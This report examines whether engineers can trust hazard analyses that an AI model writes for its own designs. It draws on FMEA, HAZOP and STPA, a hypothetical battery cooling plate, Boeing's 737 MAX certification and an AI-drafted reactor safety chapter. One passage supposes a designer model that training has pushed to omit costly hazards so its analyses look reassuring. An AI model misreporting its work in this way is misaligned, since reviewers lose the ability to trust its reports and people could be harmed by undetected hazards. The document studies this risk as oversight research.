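# Trusting hazard analyses written by the AI system that generated the design

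## Hazard analysis, and what changes when the designer is a model

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with their causes, effects and safeguards. Engineers carry one out on chemical plants, aircraft, cars and medical devices, preferably while the design can still change, and give the written result to the people who must approve the design. Some industries are legally required to do this. For example, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires employers with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards" of each process. Employers have a fairly free choice of method, but the work must be done by a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including at least one employee who knows that particular process from experience.

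An AI system that produces an engineering design (the designer model) can also write the hazard analysis for it. A hazard analysis or explanation written by the designer model is a self-written analysis. How far an approver can rely on one depends on what it contains and what it leaves out, and the method of analysis influences both.

### Three methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and records in a table how each part can fail, what would cause the failure, and how it would affect first nearby parts and then the whole system. US military procedures described the method in 1949, NASA's contractors were using it by the early 1960s, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. Analysts usually assume that only one thing fails at a time and that power and other inputs stay normal. The method therefore suits parts that break, but it can miss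 harm that happens only when two things go wrong together.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method developed at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s, starts from the flows and steps of a process. A team divides the plant into sections and writes down what should happen in each, for instance that coolant runs through a given pipe at a given rate. It then applies a fixed list of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse" and a few others) to each quantity in the section. For "less flow", the team looks for causes and consequences and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough. The chair is independent of the design team, and a design engineer attends to explain the design.

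System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, looks for unsafe commands and feedback between parts that may all be working as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for it with the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements. Although no part had failed, the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

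An STPA analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then diagrams which parts of the system command which others and what feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause harm if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that would lead to each of these harmful cases. Even a small system with 5 components and 20 commands can yield 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios, according to Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, though they developed the method themselves.

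### A cooling plate with 200 rows

Suppose a carmaker needs a cooling plate for a battery pack, a flat piece of metal that sits under the cells and carries coolant through internal channels. An engineer gives a model the dimensions of the pack, the heat from each cell, the pump pressure and a weight limit. The model designs a plate whose channels branch, narrow and rejoin in a pattern that no engineer can explain. In simulation, it cools better than the plate it would replace.

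The model also supplies an FMEA with 200 rows, which cover only 40 distinct hazards because several rows can end in the same harm. For example, a cracked weld, a hardened seal and a loose fitting can all let coolant reach live terminals. One row reads as follows.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Safeguard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal at coolant inlet | Coolant leaks past the seal | Coolant reaches cell terminals; short circuit, possible fire | Seal hardens after years of heat | Pressure test at assembly; leak sensor in the pack tray | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 |

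The rating is the product of three scores, each from 1 to 10 on this worksheet. Severity is 9, since a fire could kill someone. Occurrence is 3, since such seals rarely fail. Detection is 4, with higher scores for failures that are harder to notice in time. Engineers call the product the risk priority number and use it to decide which rows need attention first. The number is crude, since a minor fault with scores of 3, 6 and 6 also gets 108. The car industry's joint handbook replaced it in 2019 with a scheme of action priorities, but that scheme also rates only hazards that have a row.

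The table has no row for a flake of sealant clogging one narrow coolant channel. The coolant flows through the neighbouring channels instead, so the total flow and the outlet temperature hardly change, and the controller does not speed up the pump. The single cell above the blocked channel overheats. A lithium-ion cell that gets hot enough can catch fire and ignite the cells around it. The table does have rows for a failed pump and a blocked inlet, but both warm the whole pack and trip an alarm.

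Another method might have found this problem. A HAZOP team would have considered "less flow" in that channel if it had treated each channel as a separate section, but could easily have missed it if it had treated the whole plate as one. An STPA analyst might have found it by asking when the pump controller could fail to send a command to raise the flow. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) includes flawed assumptions among the causes the method can identify, and the assumption here would be that the coolant is always clean. Neither method is guaranteed to find such a problem. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, because new kinds of failure are discovered only through incidents, often years after the design is final.

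### A reading of the design, or a report on how it came about

A hazard analysis written by the designer model can be derived from the finished design alone, as the row about the inlet seal is. Anyone with the drawings, the material data and enough time could have written that row or could check it, and whether it is true does not depend on the designer model having written it.

The document can also report why the model designed the plate as it did. Suppose it adds that one channel narrows to under a millimetre because the cell above it ran coolest in the load data. A reviewer can measure the channel and look up the cell's temperature, and may find both are as stated, but the drawings can't show whether the temperature is the reason for the narrowing. Only the designer model could give this information, and it would be useful because, if the reason is true, the design depends on that cell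 staying cool, which it might not do for a driver with different habits. At a HAZOP meeting, the design engineer answers such questions, and colleagues can check the answers against notes, earlier drafts and their own memory of the project.

A single sentence often includes both a feature of the design and the reason for it. In "The wall is thicker here to resist pressure", a reviewer can measure the thickness, but the stated purpose may be an account of the design process or only a plausible guess made afterwards.

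### Two ways to lose the same row

The clogged channel may be missing from the hazard analysis because of a capability gap, in which either the designer model fails to identify the hazard or the reviewer cannot judge the model's description of it. In the first case, every simulation behind the design may have used clean coolant, so no plate ever clogged. In the second, an early draft may have included a row about uneven flow at one junction, but the reviewer could not tell what the channels were for and deleted it as irrelevant.

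A model can also recognise an item and still leave it off a list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missing and wrong words. As the models grew larger, their judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and their listing score from 0.26 to 0.48. These models answered without reasoning first. When a newer model had room to reason, the gap closed almost entirely on tasks with a compact rule. Hazards have no such rule, and reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write software tests from a prose description, a task that is probably closer to hazard analysis.

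The row may instead be missing because of an incentive gap, which exists when the author of the analysis gains from a reassuring document or was trained in a way that rewards one. Human authors have this problem too, and Boeing's assessment of its own flight-control software on the 737 MAX is a well-known case. For a model, the pressure would come through training. Suppose the developer scored practice documents by how readily reviewers approved them. A row about a worn seal wouldn't lower the score, because the seal is easy to replace, but a row about a channel that is too narrow would, because fixing it requires a new plate. After enough rounds, the model would write fewer rows of the second kind, whether or not it had anything like an intention to hide them.

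In all of these cases the reviewer receives the same 200 rows, but the remedies differ. A more capable designer model, or better simulations, could reveal a hazard that the first model missed. Neither would do much about training that rewards a model for staying silent about hazards, and a more capable model might write a more convincing document. Siddique similarly points out that when people and models write documents together, two FMEA tables can look identical even though one records an independent search and the other a list that somebody accepted from a model.

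### Why a missing row is harder to find than a false one

A false entry is an incorrect statement in the analysis. If the pack tray has no leak sensor, the row about the inlet seal contains a false entry, and a reviewer who checks the tray drawing will find it. An omission is a real hazard that the analysis does not mention, such as the clogged channel, so the reviewer has to search the design from scratch to find it. Chen and colleagues describe a missing item as "an absence whose discovery is the authoring problem itself".

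People had trouble noticing omissions long before language models. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people, including experienced garage mechanics, a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven branches, including "all other problems", and participants estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged under each. Some saw a version without three of the main branches. They would have moved those breakdowns to "all other problems" if they had noticed what was missing, but they mostly did not. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error of the same kind. Expertise helps, but reviewers have less of it to draw on for a plate whose channels nobody can explain.

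Models that review documents show a similar weakness, at least outside engineering. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, the models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues ran a comparable test on clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A model read a consultation transcript and scored two versions of the note, one sound and one with a single planted error. Across eight reviewer setups, the flawed note scored lower in 79 to 94% of cases when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

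The same paper also cites contrary evidence from an earlier study with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors of fact. The tendency to miss omissions may therefore belong more to machine reviewers than to review in general. But a physician knows roughly what a note on chest pain should contain, and nobody has comparable expectations of this plate.

Fox and colleagues recovered part of the lost detection by changing the task to listing every fact in the transcript and then checking the note for each one. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether language models notice deleted text, likewise found that models do much better when a placeholder marks the gap. A hazard analyst has no transcript to list facts from. The closest equivalent is probably the grid of sections and guide words in a HAZOP, where an empty box shows that nobody has considered "less flow"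 at that point. But the grid would have a box for the clogged channel only if somebody had first divided the plate into channels.

Siddique argues that a reviewer who starts from a finished list spends most of the time checking it rather than looking for missing hazards, because that search has no definite end. In his rough example, a reviewer working alone would find 85% of the hazards, and a model's draft contains 65%. If the draft narrows the reviewer's thinking, takes up most of the effort and is used to justify a shorter schedule, the reviewer adds about 3 points and the final document contains 68%. He assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, and under milder assumptions the loss shrinks or disappears.

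### Why reviewers want the document anyway

One reason is the time a hazard analysis takes. A HAZOP of a medium-sized chemical plant, with some 1,200 pieces of equipment, takes about 40 meetings of a team of five or more. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that builds a tool for this work, describes expert workshops and repeated review cycles as a bottleneck that gets worse as systems grow more complex. A model can produce 200 rows of an analysis in minutes. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80%. That is a sales figure, and experts who have graded AI-written analyses found their quality uneven. But even a draft that needs heavy correction may save a team days of typing out obvious failures.

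The other reason is that the model may have information about the plate that the reviewers lack. It may have tried thousands of other shapes before the final one. Some of those could have failed because one channel carried too much of the load, or because a small change in width left a single cell hot. A reviewer with only the finished drawing would have to think of varying that channel and then rerun the simulations to find this out. The designer model could report it in one line of the FMEA, if it has the information in a form it can report and if its training has not led it to omit such lines.

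## Boeing's own safety assessment of the 737 MAX flight-control software

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people on board died. In each case, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer hold it up. Boeing had studied this malfunction in 2012, and one of its test pilots had found it catastrophic in a simulator. In its hazard assessment, Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would deal with it in time.

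The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's investigators received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgements about motives should be treated with some caution, but it quotes internal emails at length and includes Boeing's replies.

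### How a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator

An airliner design needs a type certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises companies to make some of these findings on its behalf. Boeing employs the people in its ODA unit, but they legally represent the FAA when they review a design. Boeing's ordinary engineers give this unit their test results and analyses, the unit decides whether these satisfy the regulations, and the FAA supervises and audits the unit.

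The FAA decides which parts of a project to delegate in this way. For the 737 MAX, it initially delegated 35 of 93 certification plans, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The US Secretary of Transportation set up this panel of aviation experts, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, after the crashes. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans by the House committee's slightly different count. The Special Committee attributes such shifts to changes in the FAA's confidence in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. Boeing wrote those risk analyses, so a reassuring one could reduce scrutiny of later ones.

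The FAA also treated the MAX as an amendment to the 737 design it first approved in 1967. Its review therefore concentrated on what had changed and depended heavily on how Boeing described the changes.

### What MCAS did

Boeing started the MAX programme in 2011 because Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient competitor. It decided to fit larger engines to the existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the new engines had to be mounted further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could now push the nose up further, towards a stall. In one test manoeuvre the control column also became easier to pull as the nose rose, although FAA rules require a smooth response.

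Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the angle of attack was too high, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots, to push the nose down. If the sensor reading was falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly and unnecessarily.

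Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention using the switches, so the next crew did not know they had been used.

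### Why the hazard rating mattered

Engineers rate an aircraft malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating means stricter design requirements. A catastrophic malfunction is one that would probably kill several people and destroy the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never be catastrophic. A design that relied on one sensor would therefore have been hard to reconcile with a catastrophic rating for unwanted MCAS activation.

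In 2012 two Boeing pilots tried the malfunction in a simulator during a tight turn. One recognised and countered it in about four seconds, with some teamwork in the cockpit. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. On 1 November an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether to rate the failure as hazardous, because pilots trained on the system would react quickly, or as catastrophic, because "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

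In the internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS, Boeing's engineers classified the failure as hazardous, provided that pilots had training and worked as a team. They wrote that a typical reaction took about four seconds, and noted in the same paragraph that the failure would be catastrophic if the reaction took more than ten seconds. As far as the email shows, the "typical" time came from one of only two pilots.

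This first mistake looks mainly like ignorance. The engineers asked the right question, but two test pilots could not show how quickly ordinary airline crews would react, and Boeing settled on the more favourable answer without finding out. The later handling of the ten-second result was a failure of communication. Boeing repeated the result in six versions of the document between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA wrote, approved or received these documents, but Boeing could find no record that anyone had sent them to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it. The MAX programme's general manager and its chief project engineer both told the House committee that they had not known about the result.

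### "An addition to Speed Trim"

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. The 737 already had a function called Speed Trim, which also moved the stabiliser. According to an email summarising the meeting, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to call it MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to this plan.

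Boeing's own records show that this was an incentive problem. An entry in the company's compliance database about the same discussion recorded a complaint that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training. A central goal of the programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. That same month, the chief project engineer included the effect of MCAS on this goal in a list of risks to the project.

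Boeing replied that its employees had told the FAA about MCAS by name over many years and had expressly called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence and notes that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting. MCAS was also technically part of the Speed Trim system. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it early on as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

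The FAA produced 88 issue papers on features of the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had known how MCAS worked. The panel thought such a paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise the nose.

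### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

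Boeing put the redesign's new limit into its internal requirements that same day. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version during test flights. However, the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. An FAA engineer who relied on those documents would have been assessing the earlier, weaker software. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment, but it found no breach of the regulations.

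Communication failed here, but incentives probably also affected what pilots were told. About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. Boeing's chief executive later explained that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft rather than details of its systems. That principle is reasonable, but leaving MCAS out also served the cost and training goals from 2013.

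The removal also undermined the hazard rating. Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise it, but most now did not know that MCAS existed. Yet the paragraph on reaction times stayed almost unchanged in later versions of the internal document. The equivalent in an FMEA would be removing the leak sensor from a battery pack but keeping the score that depended on it.

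The FAA originally retained approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the second because some information needed correction, and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing at the same time. It certified the aircraft in March.

### One sensor, and repeated activation

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors are mounted on the outside of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. A Bloomberg analysis cited by the House committee found at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

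Boeing already knew how to build a safer version of MCAS, because it had done so for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to lower the nose. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

Several engineers working on the MAX also saw the danger. In December 2015 an engineer authorised to represent the FAA asked by email whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his own adjustments, an engineer asked by email what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that he did not consider repeated activation a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position,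 as happened in both crashes.

Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that false readings required no redesign. According to the minutes, other systems would react to the fault and the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison", although its reach had quadrupled less than three months earlier. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. It had recorded their reasons in an email about the meeting, but not in its formal certification records.

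The answer about MCAS shutting down came from simple ignorance of Boeing's own design. The larger failure was that the engineers' concerns did not reach people who could have acted on them. Nobody reported the concerns to the FAA, nor was anyone required to. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He told the committee that the engineers on the programme reported to the heads of their own disciplines rather than to him.

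### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that an unwanted activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the electric motor keeps moving the stabiliser. In its guidance, the FAA presumes that pilots will recognise this fault and respond within four seconds. The international panel found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

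A false reading from the sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and made the airspeed and altitude displays unreliable. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the unwanted nose-down movement together with these effects. Boeing's engineers had assessed the movement separately from the sensor failure most likely to cause it. An analyst can easily make the same mistake in an FMEA by completing a row on a software malfunction without considering the other effects of the sensor failure that caused it.

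The safety board examined the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two MCAS activations if the pilot did not correct for them. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air accident flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

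Neither Boeing nor the FAA knew how long pilots would take to react. A closer FAA review might have helped least here, because the four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance. Past accidents and Boeing's simulator result both gave reason to doubt the figure, but the FAA apparently never received the simulator result.

### Whether this was self-certification

Self-certification can mean that a product's maker does some or all of the safety assessment. By that definition, Boeing certified part of its own aircraft. The FAA has said that delegation is not self-certification, because the agency keeps the legal authority and supervises the work. In a statement about Boeing's current powers, the FAA (2026) describes the company's ODA unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA".

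Part of this defence is convincing. The FAA chose what to delegate, and for most of the project it did not delegate the safety analyses that covered MCAS. The claim of independence is weaker. A member of the unit agreed to the plan for describing MCAS, and others saw the ten-second result but, as far as anyone could establish, did not report it. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure by Boeing on members of the unit, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA did not accept its reply.

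The Special Committee defended the existing system, including delegation. It called certification effective and cited a fall in deaths on US airlines from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. These figures exclude the two MAX crashes, which happened on foreign airlines during the US government's 2019 fiscal year. With roughly a billion US passengers a year, counting the 346 deaths in those crashes would have added about 35 per 100 million to the 2019 figure.

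The experts the committee interviewed also agreed that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. This is plausible, because MCAS was a change to the 737 and the FAA could have examined it closely under either procedure. The committee did recommend more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft. It described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". This approach may have encouraged people to speak freely, but it also made the committee more dependent on what the FAA, Boeing and others chose to tell it.

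### Whether the FAA could have done the work

The main practical argument for delegation is that the FAA has neither the staff nor the specialist knowledge to do the work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, gives figures of roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. The post cites no source for them. But an FAA employee complained in a 2019 memo that managers were delegating a safety assessment for Boeing's 787 because the agency could not otherwise "support the airplane delivery schedule".

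The FAA could not have repeated all of Boeing's aerodynamic work on the MAX, but it didn't need to. An experienced engineer could have seen that the hazard rating for MCAS was doubtful just from knowing that the software used one sensor, could activate repeatedly and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and that one of two test pilots had reacted too slowly. The shortage of staff explains why the FAA relied on Boeing's documents, but not why those documents lacked this information.

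In other cases FAA specialists knew enough, but their managers overruled them. Eighteen FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, objected to a decision about the danger an engine failure posed to the MAX's rudder cable. In February 2019 FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later. In a draft internal survey, 43% of responding FAA employees said the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns.

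More engineers would probably help the FAA ask better questions, though it may still have to delegate much of the detailed work. But it also needs the manufacturer to share unfavourable test results, and it needs managers who are willing to act on them.

### The 2020 law and delegation in late 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the workings and possible failures of systems that act without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve individual members of a manufacturer's ODA unit. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) mentions further requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors, which include pilots' reactions to alarms. Boeing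 would now find it much harder to justify withholding a result like the ten-second reaction.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October 2026. It was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the law, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA required changes to the flight controls, including an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Boeing plans to introduce on the other MAX versions. One approval cannot show how well the new rules work, particularly when regulators had strong reason to examine the aircraft closely.

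Congress kept delegation, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority (ODA) for three years. The FAA had taken back one power, issuing the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA reported comparable findings about production quality in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it returned full responsibility for the certificates to Boeing. The FAA still inspects production. In November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

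Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's inspections directly with its own. By contrast, a 2023 attempt to return the power had no objective criteria, an inspector general found, according to View from the Wing. But an airworthiness certificate mainly confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. The dangerous version of MCAS was part of the approved design, so such inspections would not have caught it. To test Boeing's hazard assessments in the same way, the FAA would have to write some of its own for the same systems and compare the two.

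### A manufacturer and a model as authors

Several of Boeing's mistakes could recur when a model writes the hazard analysis for its own design. For the battery cooling plate, the model's scores determine which of the 200 rows engineers look at first, as Boeing's rating influenced whether MCAS needed a second sensor. If the model narrows a channel in its final revision, some rows may still describe the previous version. A simulation in which one cell overheated may stay in the model's working files and never reach the FMEA. The reviewers may also share one of the model's assumptions, such as that the coolant is clean, as the FAA shared Boeing's assumption about four seconds.

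The incentives are less similar. Boeing wanted to save money and compete with Airbus, and its chief project engineer received company shares after the MAX's first flight in January 2016. A model has no shares or delivery dates, but it may have learned in training to write reassuring documents because they earned approval. Evidence of this would be harder for investigators to find than the 2013 email was.

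Boeing also had a great deal to lose. After the crashes it faced lawsuits, and regulators grounded the MAX around the world. The risk of such losses did not prevent the mistakes, but it gave Boeing some reason to look for hazards before they harmed customers. The model bears no legal liability. The carmaker or the model's developer might be liable, which gives them a reason to check the analysis but not the knowledge to do it.

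Years before the crashes, Boeing engineers questioned the software's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and the effect of a slow pilot reaction. An AI model that designs a system alone has no colleagues to raise such concerns. An engineering team could ask other models to criticise the design, although those models might make the same mistakes. Some safety standards require an independent assessor for similar reasons.

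Congress could also obtain emails and meeting minutes that recorded the Boeing engineers' objections, and investigators could question the people involved. A model's developer can keep a more complete record, including every draft and simulation, but it has to decide to do so before anything goes wrong. Even then, the reasons the model wrote down may not be the ones that shaped the design. If the developer has kept the same version of the model, investigators can run it again on the cooling plate, change one detail of the task and see which hazards appear or disappear, which they couldn't do with Boeing's engineers.

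## A reactor safety chapter and other hazard documents written by language models

In early 2026 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a safety analysis for a small reactor. Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and estimated that such drafts could halve the time needed to write the analysis. But the tool nearly doubled the permitted leak rate of the containment building and described safety systems that belong to other kinds of reactor. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory set up the test and what went wrong.

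### How the tool drafted the chapter

The chapter belongs to a Preliminary Documented Safety Analysis, which the US Department of Energy reviews before it authorises a nuclear facility. The analysis describes the facility, analyses hazards and accidents, and explains how the operator will manage safety. The facility was a test building in Idaho, converted from the containment of an old experimental reactor, that can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The team assumed that the building would hold a high-temperature gas reactor of a generic design that exists only on paper. The chapter describes the plant in general terms and summarises its safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

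The team uploaded design descriptions, engineering calculations and official guidance. The software cut these into passages, typically of about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team then wrote a prompt for each section of the chapter, and the software gave the passages that best matched the prompt to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Several instances of GPT-4o shared the work of coordinating, looking up information, writing and reviewing.

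The design documents limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 psi. The tool wrote 10,500, a figure that appears in none of its sources. Analysts use a limit like this to calculate how much radioactive gas could escape in an accident. A test crew that relied on the wrong figure could pass a building that leaks nearly twice as much as the design allows. A reviewer can find a false entry like this by checking it against the design documents.

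The tool also mentioned an emergency core cooling system and a system that controls the reactor with boric acid. Both are typical of water-cooled reactors, and the gas reactor's design relies on neither. One reviewer noticed a stated power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the building can host, and suspected that the model was generalising from larger gas reactors. Details borrowed from other reactors are dangerous in a safety document. For example, a reader who believed that this reactor had an emergency cooling system might accept an overheating hazard as already dealt with.

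Some errors depended on the software's settings. The team varied how closely a passage had to match the prompt before the tool could use it. With a loose match, the tool added features that many nuclear plants have but that the source documents did not clearly support, such as a secondary control centre. With the strictest match, it left out real details, including the wind and snow loads on the building. In another test, when neighbouring passages shared no text, the tool described the reactor building at length but did not reliably cover the cooling structures. The team judged these differences by reading the outputs and mostly did not repeat the runs, so some differences may be due to chance. Still, they suggest that a setting the reviewer never sees can cause an omission.

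The software that looked up passages also could not process tables or images. The reviewers found that many parameters and diagrams from the source documents' tables and images were missing. An FMEA is a table, so some of the plant's known failure modes may never have reached GPT-4o.

The safety analysts also complained that the text was wordy and repetitive, and that it often described what a section should contain instead of supplying it. Scraps of prompts and of conversations between the GPT-4o instances had ended up in the chapter. One reviewer wrote that it "fails to clearly delineate safety classification or system boundaries". This is a more serious fault than clumsy prose because the safety classification determines how strictly engineers must design and test each part.

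### Scores of 2.5, 3.3 and 5

GPT-4o was already an old model when the laboratory tested it. The government cloud the laboratory used allowed nothing newer than the GPT-4 series. To see how much the choice of model mattered, the team gave the same prompt for the section on the plant's major structures to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each text received scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

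| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak rate. Claude also described all four parts of the cooling system with their parameters and cited a numbered section of a source document for each technical detail. This is good evidence that newer models make fewer of GPT-4o's errors when they summarise technical files, but not strong evidence of how many fewer, because the comparison covers one section and the three products also differ in how they retrieve and handle documents. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not say who gave the scores, and the outside safety analysts reviewed only GPT-4o's chapter.

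Even the text with full marks is inconsistent about how many channels the reactor protection system has. This system shuts the reactor down when readings become dangerous. The text first describes "2-out-of-4" voting, in which the reactor shuts down if any two of four channels detect a problem, but two sentences later it names only three channels, A, B and C. Claude may have copied the mismatch faithfully from the design documents. Even so, a safety analyst would want to know the number of channels, because it affects whether the system still works when one channel is out for repair and another fails. The case study quotes the passage as an example of good technical detail and does not mention the discrepancy.

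ChatGPT's version left out the reactor protection system but still scored 3, which the scoring guide defines as meeting minimum expectations. The omission was easy to find here because both the source documents and Claude's version included the system.

### The estimate of 50 percent

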